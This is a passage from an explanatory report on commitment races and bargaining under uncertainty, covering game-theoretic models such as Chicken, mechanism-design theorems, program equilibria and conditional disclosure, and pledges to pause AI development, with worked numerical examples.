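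The same reasoning can protect an agent from threats. If the agent would refuse to yield even after seeing the other driver throw away his steering wheel, and the other driver can predict this, he has no reason to throw it away. The hope is that agents who choose policies from this early standpoint will also see the value of a rule that is good for everyone, since none of them yet knows who will be in the stronger position.

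Whether this works depends on the agents' priors. Suppose a driver in the original game of Chicken, where a crash has a payoff of −10, compares two policies: always going straight, and swerving if the other driver has committed. A responsive opponent predicts the driver's policy, so he swerves if the driver always goes straight and commits if the driver would swerve in response. An unresponsive opponent always goes straight. The swerving policy therefore gets −1 against either type. Always going straight has the same payoffs as throwing away the wheel, so it is better when the probability of a responsive opponent is above 0.82.

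Suppose two updateless drivers each start with a probability of 0.9 that the other is responsive. Each expects to earn −0.1 by always going straight, which beats the −1 from swerving, so both adopt that policy and crash. If they had each started with 0.7, both would have been willing to swerve. Both pairs reason correctly from their priors. The first pair crashes because each driver is confident that the other is responsive and won't revise its policy when that turns out to be false.

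An agent could try to learn more before fixing its policy, but this raises the original problem again. If the agent adjusts to what it learns about an opponent, it gives him a reason to be stubborn, and even predicting what he is likely to do is a way of learning about him. The agent can't avoid this by learning everything and then deciding which facts to ignore, because that decision would also depend on what it had learned. For each kind of information, it has to weigh the benefit of knowing it against the bargaining power it might lose. Some information is probably safe to learn, and clever agents may find enough of it to coordinate well, but they won't necessarily agree on which information is safe.

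Becoming updateless can also be part of the race. Kokotajlo compares it to making a whole set of commitments at once, and thinks agents would have strong incentives to do it as early as possible. He once resolved to be updateless, and is now glad he could not make the resolution binding.

### A delay before commitments bind

Another approach is to change the rules for making commitments. *Boomerang*, a proposal posted online, describes a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, on which every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, each party secretly decides whether to keep its commitment and sends the system a coded version of the decision. Nobody can read the coded version, but it prevents the party from changing the decision later. The party reveals the decision after the deadline.

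In the proposal's version of Chicken, the payoffs are −100 for a crash, −20 for swerving and 10 for winning. One second after the start, Alice commits to going straight. Bob, who hasn't noticed, does the same a second later. With ordinary commitments they would crash. Under the proposal, each has a minute to discover the clash and decide whether to keep or cancel the commitment. A party may make this decision depend on someone else's only if the other commitment becomes final first. Alice's does, so Bob can decide to cancel his if she keeps hers. She keeps hers, and Bob swerves.

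Bob can't frighten Alice by deciding to go straight no matter what, because she won't see his decision before hers is final. By making his decision depend on hers, he gets 10 if she cancels, just as he would by going straight, and loses 20 instead of 100 if she doesn't. So the conditional decision is the better choice whatever he believes about her.

Alice has a harder decision, because she doesn't know whether Bob will be this sensible. If the probability that he will be is *p*, keeping her commitment earns her 110*p* − 100 on average, while canceling it and swerving earns −20. She should keep it only if *p* is above about 0.73. The delay lets both sides learn each other's commitments, but not each other's types.

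The extra time also lets them look for a better outcome. Under an additional rule, Alice can make her decision depend on a later commitment by Bob. He could offer that, if she stops her car, he will stop his, declare her the braver driver and pay her 1. She would then get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20.

*Boomerang* argues that the hardest part would be getting people to use the system. Someone who can commit faster elsewhere has no reason to accept a delay, and one reader objected for the same reason that such a person would simply make an irrevocable commitment outside it. The paper's answer is that if nearly everyone used the system, its commitments could be much easier to make and more credible than any others. Even then, a party might refuse to yield in order to build a ruthless reputation, or hire a trusted agent to submit a decision it had already announced. The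 proposal seems best suited to accidental clashes between parties that would rather avoid them, and much weaker against someone who wants to exploit the others' caution.

### Committing without looking

In a game of chicken, a blindfolded driver can't see the other driver throw away his steering wheel, so the move can't intimidate him. If the other driver knows about the blindfold, he gains nothing by throwing the wheel away. This is strategic ignorance, which means avoiding information because having it would weaken one's position.

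*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay, builds a solution on this idea. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The author considers two distant systems that learn about each other only by running simulations. Because nothing can influence a system until it chooses to simulate the other, each can take its time and commit to a reasonable demand before running the simulation.

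The two demands may still overlap, so the author adds a rule to limit the damage. Suppose each side has committed to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half the amount by which its own share falls short of 51 percent. Each side's punishment increases the other's shortfall, which leads to more punishment, but the process settles with each keeping 47 percent.

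The second part of the punishment discourages greed. Without it, a side could demand 70 percent in the hope of meeting someone who asked for only 30, and would still keep 49 percent if it was wrong. But under the same rule, each side loses three points for every percentage point that both demand above half, so two sides that demanded 60 percent would keep only 20 percent each. The method therefore depends on both sides having similar ideas of a fair share, and two systems with the standards in Kokotajlo's example might not have them.

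Within days, the author had found a flaw that might be fatal. One side could add an exception under which it yields to an opponent that made itself completely unyielding before that opponent could have known about the exception. This avoids a pointless fight with an opponent that can no longer be persuaded, and it can't encourage anyone who doesn't know about it. But if enough agents reason this way, those that blindly commit to extreme demands will do best, and the race to commit starts again.

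Another reader suggested that refusing such an opponent is still worthwhile because it punishes the earlier decision to become unyielding. The author thought this might be right but was no longer sure that the races would end fairly. The essay's remaining, more modest claim is that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, graduated punishment can prevent a disaster.

Staying ignorant may also be difficult. The author had already worried that a system deciding what to demand might accidentally imagine the other too accurately. Unlike a driver, who can put on a blindfold, an agent thinking about how to bargain can hardly avoid thinking about whom it will bargain with.

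### Making a clash less costly

If parties can't be sure of avoiding incompatible commitments, they can try to make the resulting conflict less destructive. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to a conflict that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would have used. The parties therefore don't need to agree on what is fair or how likely the other side is to yield.

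The brother and sister could make such a change by agreeing that if both turn out to be bound to take everything, a judge will divide 0.4 of the estate equally between them and give the rest to charity. Each would get 0.2 in that case instead of nothing. Both would attempt a commitment with or without this agreement, so it raises their average payoff from 0.375 to 0.425.

A change is harder to make safe when it might alter what people do. Suppose two drivers fit thick bumpers to their cars, reducing the harm from a crash from 10 to 3. Of the two policies compared earlier, always going straight is now better when the probability of a responsive opponent is above 0.5, instead of 0.82. Two drivers who both put that probability at 0.7 would have been willing to swerve without the bumpers, but with them they both go straight and crash. To benefit safely, they must also commit to driving as if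 the harm from a crash were still 10.

Both sides also have to adopt the improvement before their other commitments rule it out. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that studies conflict involving AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026. The idea is attractive partly because designers of AI systems could set up such safeguards now and leave the choice of bargaining strategy until they or the systems know more. These safeguards could limit the damage from a reckless commitment, though they wouldn't stop anyone from making one.

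### Dividing twelve euros

Theories of incompatible commitment mostly describe bargainers who care only about their own payoffs. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested how 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargained in practice. Pairs of students divided 12 euros. One proposed a division, and the other could accept or reject it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

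Each student played one of three versions of the game for 16 rounds, with a different partner each round. In the first, neither player could commit, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer and the proposer could take nearly everything. In the second, the responder could first announce a binding minimum share. Theory predicts that she will demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 he would get anyway. In the third, both could commit simultaneously. Theory again predicts that the responder will demand 10, because the proposer gains nothing by committing when he can wait to see her commitment and then offer exactly that amount.

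Responders used their power much less than they could have. Their commitments averaged about 6.4 euros, and nobody demanded 10. Proposers in the game without commitment were greedier, and seven of them sometimes asked for at least 10 euros. When both players could commit, responders were more cautious, making fewer demands above 6. Proposers often committed too, usually to half.

In the later rounds of both games with commitment, students realized nearly 100 percent of the possible gains, even though the ability to commit could have led to more deadlocks. Students in the game without commitment kept losing money through rejected offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this pattern. A responder who makes a modest commitment leaves the proposer room to choose, and the proposer may respond by being fair.

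The students also had more than one reasonable standard of fairness to choose from. Since the proposer was guaranteed 2 euros, both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would give him 7 and the responder 5, but most commitments were close to 6 each. People from the same university, looking at the same sum of money, settled on an obvious split without discussing it. They also had several rounds to learn what others would do, and they knew that every commitment would hold. Kokotajlo's two AI systems have none of these advantages when they meet.

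Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which responders chose both a minimum offer and a penalty for backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the commitment fully credible. In some sessions, responders learned before choosing whether the proposer had committed. They made much the same commitments as responders who didn't know, so they seem to have paid little attention to the danger of a collision even when they knew the proposer had committed.

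## Can a commitment be made to depend on types that are still unknown?

Commitments often conflict because each side has bound itself to one action no matter whom it meets. A party could instead write an exception into its commitment. For instance, the company with the charging plug might commit to standing firm unless its rival is unresponsive.

As before, the company earns 4 if it stands firm and the rival yields, −2 if it yields, and −10 if both stand firm. The rival is responsive with probability *p*. If the company can verify the rival's type, the conditional commitment earns 4 against a responsive rival and −2 against an unresponsive one, for an average of 6*p* − 2. When *p* is 0.6, this is 1.6, compared with −1.6 for standing firm against everyone and −2 for yielding to everyone.

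If the company has to take the rival's word, the advantage disappears. A responsive rival that admits its type has to yield and earns −2. If it claims to be unresponsive, the company yields and the rival earns 4. Every rival will therefore claim to be unresponsive, and the company will earn −2 however large *p* is. (A pledge to pause if competitors pause is easier to apply, because it depends on what they do rather than on what they are.)

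### The price of an honest answer

The company could pay a responsive rival to admit its type. But the rival earns 6 more by lying, so the company would have to pay it 6, which leaves the company with −2 again.

The company can do better by making the lie risky. Suppose that any rival claiming to be unresponsive must start building a factory it can't abandon, and that a public lottery then decides whether the company yields. If the company yields with probability *y*, a responsive rival that lies earns 14*y* − 10 on average. An honest one earns −2, so a responsive rival gains nothing by lying as long as *y* is no more than 4/7. Economists call a rule *incentive compatible* if no type can gain by imitating another.

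With *y* at 4/7 and *p* at 0.6, the company earns about 0.23 on average. That beats both unconditional commitments but is well below 1.6, because the company has to stand firm three times in seven against rivals it knows will never yield. Once a rival has honestly said it is unresponsive, the company would rather skip the lottery and yield. If rivals expect this, they again gain by lying, so the company has to commit to the lottery too.

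An agreement would also need the rival's consent. A rule is *individually rational* if every type expects to do at least as well under it as by staying out. A responsive rival that expects to commit first and earn 4 would not accept a rule that gives it −2.

### Why some good deals must fail

In a large class of bargaining problems, no rule can avoid this kind of waste. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows her own value for the object but only the odds of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a range that overlaps the other's. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, without outside money, no rule can be incentive compatible, individually rational for every type, and certain to produce a trade whenever the buyer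 values the object more.

The theorem covers every bargaining procedure that either side is free to refuse, including those with threats and commitments. For any such procedure, a mediator could ask both sides for their values, work out what they would have done in equilibrium, and impose the result. Neither side could gain by lying to the mediator, because she could then also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure, which equilibrium rules out. This is the revelation principle.

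Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The possible gains from trade then average 1/6. One way to keep both sides honest is to pay the seller the buyer's value and charge the buyer the seller's value, so neither can get a better price by lying. But each side then receives the entire gain from the trade, so someone else has to supply an amount equal to that gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that any rule that keeps both sides honest and completes every worthwhile trade needs an average subsidy of at least 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade.

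Without a subsidy, the best rule allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain falls to 9/64, or about 0.141. A procedure studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson achieves this average gain. Both sides write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a sale would have created a gain of 0.2.

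The next table compares this with two simpler arrangements, using the same odds:

| How the two sides trade | Worthwhile trades completed | Average total gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values are known, and they split the difference | 100% | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Best rule when values are private | 56% | 0.141 | 0.070 |
| Seller commits to a take-it-or-leave-it price | 50% | 0.125 | 0.083 |
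| Price fixed at 0.5 in advance | 50% | 0.125 | 0.063 |

A seller who can commit to a final price gains more herself, but she and the buyer gain less in total. A price fixed in advance doesn't depend on either party's type, yet it achieves almost 90 percent of what the best rule does, so tailoring the terms to private types adds surprisingly little in this case.

The theorem depends on values that can fall anywhere in a range. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. But if every value in between has even a small chance of occurring, the impossibility result holds again.

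### Signing before anyone knows its type

The seller and buyer face this limit because each already knows her own value when she decides whether to take part. They might instead sign a contract ex ante, before they learn their values. *Mechanism Design and Post-Contractual Hidden Knowledge* (Rasmusen 2005) describes such cases, in which both sides know equally little when they sign and one of them learns something private afterward.

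Committing before types are known makes it much easier to get people to take part. Someone who doesn't yet know her type only has to expect a gain on average across her possible types, so the types that do well can make up for those that do badly. Getting people to report their types honestly is no easier, because they will know their types by then.

In 1979, the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a way to make honest reporting pay without a subsidy. Each side's payment depends on how much its report helps or harms the other side on average. In the example with values from 0 to 1, the object changes hands whenever the buyer reports a higher value than the seller. Whether or not it does, the buyer pays the seller:

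1/4 + (*b*² − *s*²)/2

Here *b* is the buyer's reported value and *s* is the seller's. Suppose the seller's true value is 0.4 and she considers reporting 0.5. She would keep the object in the 10 percent of cases where the buyer's value lies between 0.4 and 0.5, which is worth 0.04 to her on average. But her payment would fall by 0.045, the average amount the buyer would lose by missing those sales. Because each side bears the average loss its lie would cause the other, both report honestly and complete every worthwhile trade. Each expects to gain 1/12, and together they get the full 1/6.

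The difficulty comes when they learn their types. A seller who learns that her value is *s* expects to gain (1 − *s*)²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if *s* is above about 0.59. At a value of 1, she will almost never sell but still expects to pay the buyer 1/12. A buyer with a value below about 0.41 also expects to lose. These strong types, who are willing to trade at the fewest prices, subsidize the weak ones. About 65 percent of the time, at least one of the two would want to leave. As Myerson and Satterthwaite pointed out, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's rules can leave people who know their own preferences worse off than if they had never traded.

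An exit fee of 1/12 would keep every type in the agreement at this stage. The contract has to bind the parties more strongly if they can learn more before leaving. If a seller could wait to hear the buyer's report, for example, keeping her in might take a much larger fee. When both values are close to 1, she has to hand over an object worth almost 1 to her for a payment of about 0.25, so only a fee of about 0.75 would stop her from leaving.

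### Rules that both sides want to change

Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives a simpler example of this conflict. An object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $100 or $20 to the buyer, with equal odds. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer are weak, and the other two types are strong. If a mediator always split the difference, a weak seller would average $30 by being honest and $45 by claiming to be strong.

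Before the traders know their types, the best symmetric plan they can adopt is to trade only five times in six when exactly one of them is weak, at a price that gives the strong side no profit. A weak seller then averages $33.33 whether she lies or not. Another plan reduces those trades to one in two but gives the strong side all the profit from them. Strong traders prefer it as soon as they know their type:

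| Chance of trade when exactly one side is weak | Strong trader's average profit | Weak trader's average profit | Average before types are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | $0 | $33.33 | $16.67 |
| 1/2 | $5 | $25 | $15 |

Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, asked which rules would stay in place once people know their own types. They found a case in which everyone would vote to replace a rule, even though it was efficient given the need to give people a reason to report their types honestly. They called a rule durable if people would not unanimously reject it in this way, and proved that efficient durable rules exist. Their definition is narrower than the sense of durability used so far, because it doesn't require that a rule stop one party from walking out.

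When changing a rule requires everyone's consent, one type's discontent isn't enough to overturn it. Suppose strong traders in Myerson's example vote to switch to the second plan and weak ones vote against it. The switch then passes only if both traders are strong, but in that case the seller values the object more than the buyer does, so they can't both gain from trading it.

The more obvious threat to Myerson's first plan comes later, when the mediator blocks one in six trades between a weak and a strong party. By then both have revealed their types, and both would still gain by trading. If they expected to trade privately at the halfway price whenever this happened, a weak seller would average at least $40.83 by lying and only $34.17 by being honest. The plan therefore works only if the parties can bind themselves not to make a trade that would benefit them both.

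Under D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's rule, the parties miss no worthwhile deals, but strong types have a reason to leave. *Renegotiation-proof Mechanism Design* (Neeman and Pavlov, 2010) finds, in an example of trade between two parties, that if the parties can always renegotiate the result, no rule can both survive renegotiation and make every type willing to take part. Signing early can therefore prevent waste only if something else holds the parties to the agreement.

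### Dividing the future while the odds are even

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for signing some agreements before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In its main example, either the United States or China will gain a lead so decisive that it can take nearly all future resources. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000.

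At even odds, each country would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, but an equal split would give each of them 5,000. As one side becomes the favorite, there is less left to share after both have received the least they would accept:

| Chance that the United States would win | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
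| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Neither side can predict which way its own estimate of the odds will move, because it would already have adjusted the estimate if it could. But if the odds start even, movement in either direction shrinks the surplus, and Forethought shows that waiting also shrinks it on average from any other starting point. A country that is already ahead may hope for better terms later, but the weaker country can offer it enough to make signing now worthwhile for both.

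A fixed split, like a fixed price, is attractive because nobody has to report a type honestly. But both countries must be at the ex ante stage. If one secretly knows that it is ahead, its refusal to sign or its demands may reveal this.

The size of the gain depends on how the countries value resources. If 10,000 units were worth 10,000 times as much to them as one unit, each would want about 5,000.5 units to give up an even gamble, so neither would gain from a deal. Under Forethought's assumption, a deal is possible even if both countries are very overconfident. If each thought it had a 90 percent chance of winning, each would still settle for 3,981 units. An equal split would fail only if one of them put its chances above about 92 percent.

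The agreement is much harder to keep than to reach. A country that pulls ahead is like the seller who learns that her object is worth 1, but it has far more to gain by leaving and no court to stop it. Forethought acknowledges that sanctions and a damaged reputation would mean little to a country that was about to dominate all the others. It suggests that the two countries could grow in step, so that no single breach would be decisive. They could also build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their own builders, or create a joint force to police the agreement. These measures require each side to be able to check what the other is doing, and the decisive technologies might be easy to build in secret. Forethought is nonetheless "more hopeful than not" that an agreement could hold.

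A shorter agreement would require less of both countries. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth. But the stronger side can demand better terms when a power-sharing agreement expires, so both sides may race to become the stronger one before then.

Forethought also discusses private deals, such as one person insuring another's future wealth. Its main worry about early agreements is that people will sign before they understand what they are giving up. For example, in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth, and most people quickly sold theirs for very little. Forethought suggests limiting the share of their future resources people can stake, perhaps to 10 percent. It also suggests letting a future AI model cancel deals that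 were unwise given what people could have known at the time. That would protect people from foolish contracts, but it would also let people appeal sound contracts they regretted.

### Programs that read each other

The parties can make their commitments depend on types they can prove, instead of signing before they know their types. This idea grew out of work on simpler games without private types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz imagined each player submitting a program that plays for her and can read the other program's code.

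One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If one player submits it, the other can't do better than to submit it too, because it defects against any other program. Both then cooperate even though they play only once. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. Comparing the code also avoids a circle in which each player's decision depends on the other's.

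In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues extended the idea from programs to *commitment devices*, meaning anything that makes one player's action depend on the device another player has chosen. They showed that these devices can support a very wide range of outcomes, because players can use them to punish anyone who chooses a different device. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

Françoise Forges added private types to models of commitment devices in 2013. In her model, players can respond to each other's devices but can't prove their own types, so a responsive rival can still choose whatever device an unresponsive one would. The outcomes therefore have to be incentive compatible, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit still applies.

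*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) also lets the devices exchange proof of their owners' types. Whether a device discloses its owner's type to another player can depend on that player's device. A player can withhold her type but can't disclose a false one.

### The country with a hidden weak point

Sometimes the ability to prove one's type is enough, without making disclosure conditional. In the plug example, an unresponsive rival would prove that it was unresponsive, since the company would then yield. The company could infer that a rival offering no proof was responsive, and stand firm. Economists call this *unraveling*. An earlier version of the same work, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), explains why conditional disclosure is still necessary despite results like this.

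In their example, adapted from Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar, two countries dispute territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if Country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Country 2's army may be strong or weak, and only Country 2 knows which. It also has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors could confirm the army's strength, but they would also discover the weak point.

Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, so its expected payoff from fighting is 0.6 or 0.1. Country 1 thinks the army has a 10 percent chance of being strong. If it offers 0.1, a weak Country 2 accepts and a strong one fights, which gives Country 1 an average of 0.83. Offering 0.6 would guarantee peace but leave Country 1 with 0.4. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer and goes to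 war if Country 2 is strong.

A strong Country 2 could avoid the war by admitting inspectors, after which Country 1 would offer it 0.6. But suppose Country 1 could then gain 0.1 from a sneak attack on the weak point, costing Country 2 0.2. Country 2 would be left with 0.4, so it prefers to keep the inspectors out and fight. (Country 1 won't attack without knowing the location, because a wrong guess would cost it 0.15.)

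Conditional disclosure lets Country 2 admit inspectors on the condition that Country 1's device binds Country 1 to leave the weak point alone and to offer 0.7 to a strong opponent. If Country 2 is strong, it gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and Country 1 gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would expect from war. Country 2 can check the device before disclosing anything, so it doesn't need to trust Country 1's intentions.

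### What the theorem says

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional disclosure can support any outcome that is feasible and individually rational at the interim stage. An outcome is *feasible* if players who knew each other's types could bring it about with some joint plan, which may use a shared random signal such as a public coin toss.

With two players, this second requirement means that some punishment τ exists for which every type *t* of a player gets an average payoff *x*(*t*) that satisfies:

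*x*(*t*) ≥ max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*t*, *s*, *a*, τ(*s*))]

Here *a* is the player's own action, *s* is the other player's type, and *u* is the player's payoff. The right-hand side is her expected payoff when the other player punishes her and she makes her best reply. The punisher may use his own type in choosing the punishment but doesn't know hers, so the same punishment has to work against every type she might be. She doesn't know his type either, which is why he must not disclose it to her before punishing her.

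To prove the theorem, DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a device that checks everyone else's. If all the devices match the expected list, the players disclose their types to one another and carry out the plan. If one player has chosen a different device, the others still share their types among themselves, but they tell her nothing and punish her. The second requirement ensures that she can't do better than she would have under the plan, whatever her device does.

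Incentive compatibility no longer matters. A player may want the others to treat her as a different type, but she can't prove that she is one, and if she refuses to disclose her type, they will treat her as a deviator. Conversely, no equilibrium of the game can produce an outcome that fails either requirement.

A buyer and seller with such devices could disclose their values, trade whenever the buyer's was higher, and split the difference. They would get the full 1/6, because neither type ever does worse than it would by refusing to trade. The plug company could likewise get its 6*p* − 2. But the theorem also allows an equilibrium in which the company yields to every rival and earns −2. It shows which outcomes are possible, but the players still have to agree on one. If each player instead chooses a device designed for her own favorite outcome, the devices won't match and will punish each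 other, much like Kokotajlo's two AI systems with different standards of fairness.

### Can anyone meet the conditions?

Some types are much easier to prove than others. Inspectors can count tanks, and a bank can confirm how much money a borrower has. An unresponsive type is harder to verify because it is defined by how it would act in situations that may never arise. Outsiders can't inspect the minds of a company's directors, and the directors themselves may not know whether they would give way.

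A computer program might be able to prove more, since its code determines what it will do. But its owner has to show that this code is really in control, and code that reveals how the program makes commitments may also expose the information it was supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the commitment code and the private information in separate modules. Alternatively, AI systems could put copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies inspect each other and report only what their devices have agreed to share. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the environment would erase everything inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had anything close to the necessary transparency. A neural network's commitment may be hidden in a huge set of numbers that another developer's system can't interpret.

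The theorem also assumes that every player chooses her device sensibly. An unresponsive rival that prefers to stand firm can choose sensibly and will gladly prove its type. But a rival that is unresponsive because it isn't paying attention, like the driver who is looking at the radio, submits no device and proves nothing. If the company yields to rivals that offer no proof, responsive ones will stop offering it, but if it stands firm, it will clash with the inattentive ones. With *p* at 0.6 and half of the unresponsive rivals inattentive, the company earns an average of 0 by standing firm against everyone who offers no proof, compared with 1.6 if every unresponsive rival had proved its type.

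Disclosure doesn't help if the parties interpret the same facts differently. The theorem assumes a common prior, so once the parties have shared what they know, they agree on the odds. Suppose instead that the inspectors count Country 2's tanks correctly, but Country 1 gives Country 2 a 50 percent chance of winning while Country 2 gives itself 80 percent. Country 2 will then demand at least 0.7 of the territory and Country 1 will concede at most 0.6, so they go to war even though neither is hiding anything. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments have a similar weakness because they depend on the odds that each side assigns to the other's type.

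Finally, the devices have to recognize one another. Tennenholtz's program would defect against a copy of itself that had one extra space in the code. The economists Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes criticized this narrowness in 2012 and proposed devices that disclose their owners' types and punish devices that don't. But their devices disclose to everyone, including players they are about to punish, who can exploit the information, so the devices support fewer outcomes.

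Another remedy is to judge a program by what it does. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld designed a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates unconditionally. With ε at 1 percent, this takes about 100 nested simulations on average.

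DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this design to private types. Their program usually discloses and cooperates only if it finds that the others do so too, but occasionally it does so unconditionally. All copies use a shared random signal, so they take this shortcut together. The cost is that a deviator sometimes escapes punishment. If *M* is the most that any player can earn in the game, a deviator can gain no more than:

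*M*[1/(1 − ε)² − 1]

That is about 2 percent of *M* when ε is 1 percent, and 23 percent when ε is 10 percent. The programs no longer have to be identical, but they still need to share a random signal and a plan for every combination of types. Two strangers are unlikely to have either unless their designers arranged it beforehand.

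## Can pledges restrain competitors in models and experiments?

Competitors can rarely prove their types to one another, but any of them can make a pledge. A pledge is a public statement of future conduct, whether or not anything enforces it. Whether a pledge benefits the competitor who makes it depends largely on how likely rivals are to show restraint in return, and on how soon anyone notices if they don't.

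### A pledge to pause

Suppose two AI developers are each considering a pause. A developer earns 3 if both pause, −4 if it pauses alone, and 0 if both race. With probability *r* its rival is a reciprocator, which will pause if the developer does. Otherwise the rival is a racer, which never pauses.

If the developer pledges to pause no matter what, and keeps its word, it earns 3*r* − 4(1 − *r*) on average. Without a pledge, both sides race and the developer earns 0. The developer therefore does better by pledging only if *r* is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

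The developer could instead pledge to pause until it catches its rival racing. Suppose it has a 75 percent chance of catching a racer in time. If it does, the pledge lapses and the developer earns 0 instead of −4. It might also wrongly accuse a reciprocator, in which case both race and the developer loses the 3 it would have earned.

| What the developer pledges | Average payoff | Pays if *r* exceeds |
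|---|---|---|
| To pause whatever the rival does | 7*r* − 4 | 0.57 |
| To pause unless it catches the rival racing (75% of racers caught) | 4*r* − 1 | 0.25 |
| The same, but with 20% of reciprocators wrongly accused | 3.4*r* − 1 | 0.29 |

Verification can be fairly unreliable and still roughly halve the confidence the developer needs, but it has to tell the two types apart. If the developer accused 75 percent of all rivals, whatever they were doing, the cutoff would go back to 0.57. Speed also matters. If the developer caught every racer, but only after losing 2, the cutoff would be 0.4, so catching three-quarters of them quickly would be better.

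Stricter monitoring can leave the developer worse off. Suppose it could catch 90 percent of racers but would wrongly accuse 40 percent of reciprocators. The developer would do better than in the last row of the table if *r* were below 0.5, but worse if *r* were above 0.5, because it would then give up too many good partners.

The example leaves out what a developer would earn by racing while its rival paused. If that is less than 3, each developer wants to pause as long as the other does, and the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other will. If it is more than 3, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and even two developers that trusted each other would be tempted to cheat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says the case for racing centrally assumes a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it disputes that assumption, partly because it argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A developer's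 view of this payoff is part of its type, so rivals may not know which game it thinks it is playing.

### Pledges that wait for others

People who back a project on Kickstarter pay only if the project reaches its funding goal. Their pledge is an *assurance contract*, which takes effect only when enough others join. Suppose the two developers can sign such a contract, but racers refuse. A developer who signs earns 3 against a reciprocator and 0 against a racer. Its average payoff is 3*r*, where *r* is the probability that its rival is a reciprocator, so signing is worthwhile however small that probability is.

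A racer may sign anyway, to get the developer to pause. If half of all racers would do this, the developer earns 3*r* − 2(1 − *r*) on average and needs *r* to be above 0.4. If the developer catches three-quarters of the cheats in time, the cutoff falls to 1/7. An assurance contract removes the risk that nobody else will join, but the developer still faces the risk that signers won't comply.

With more developers, the contract must specify how many signatures it needs to take effect. Suppose there are five developers, and a willing one thinks each of the other four will independently sign with probability 0.8. If it signs, a contract that needs all five signatures has a 41 percent chance of taking effect. One that needs only four has an 82 percent chance, but it may leave one developer free to race. A developer that expects the other four to sign then has a reason to refuse and race while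 they pause. Under the stricter contract, its refusal would cancel the pause for everyone.

### Knowing how strong a rival is

The developer in the pause example is unsure of its rival's intentions and may also be unsure of its rival's strength. Learning about the rival's strength can be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

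A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when *s* equals μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

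A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. With two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

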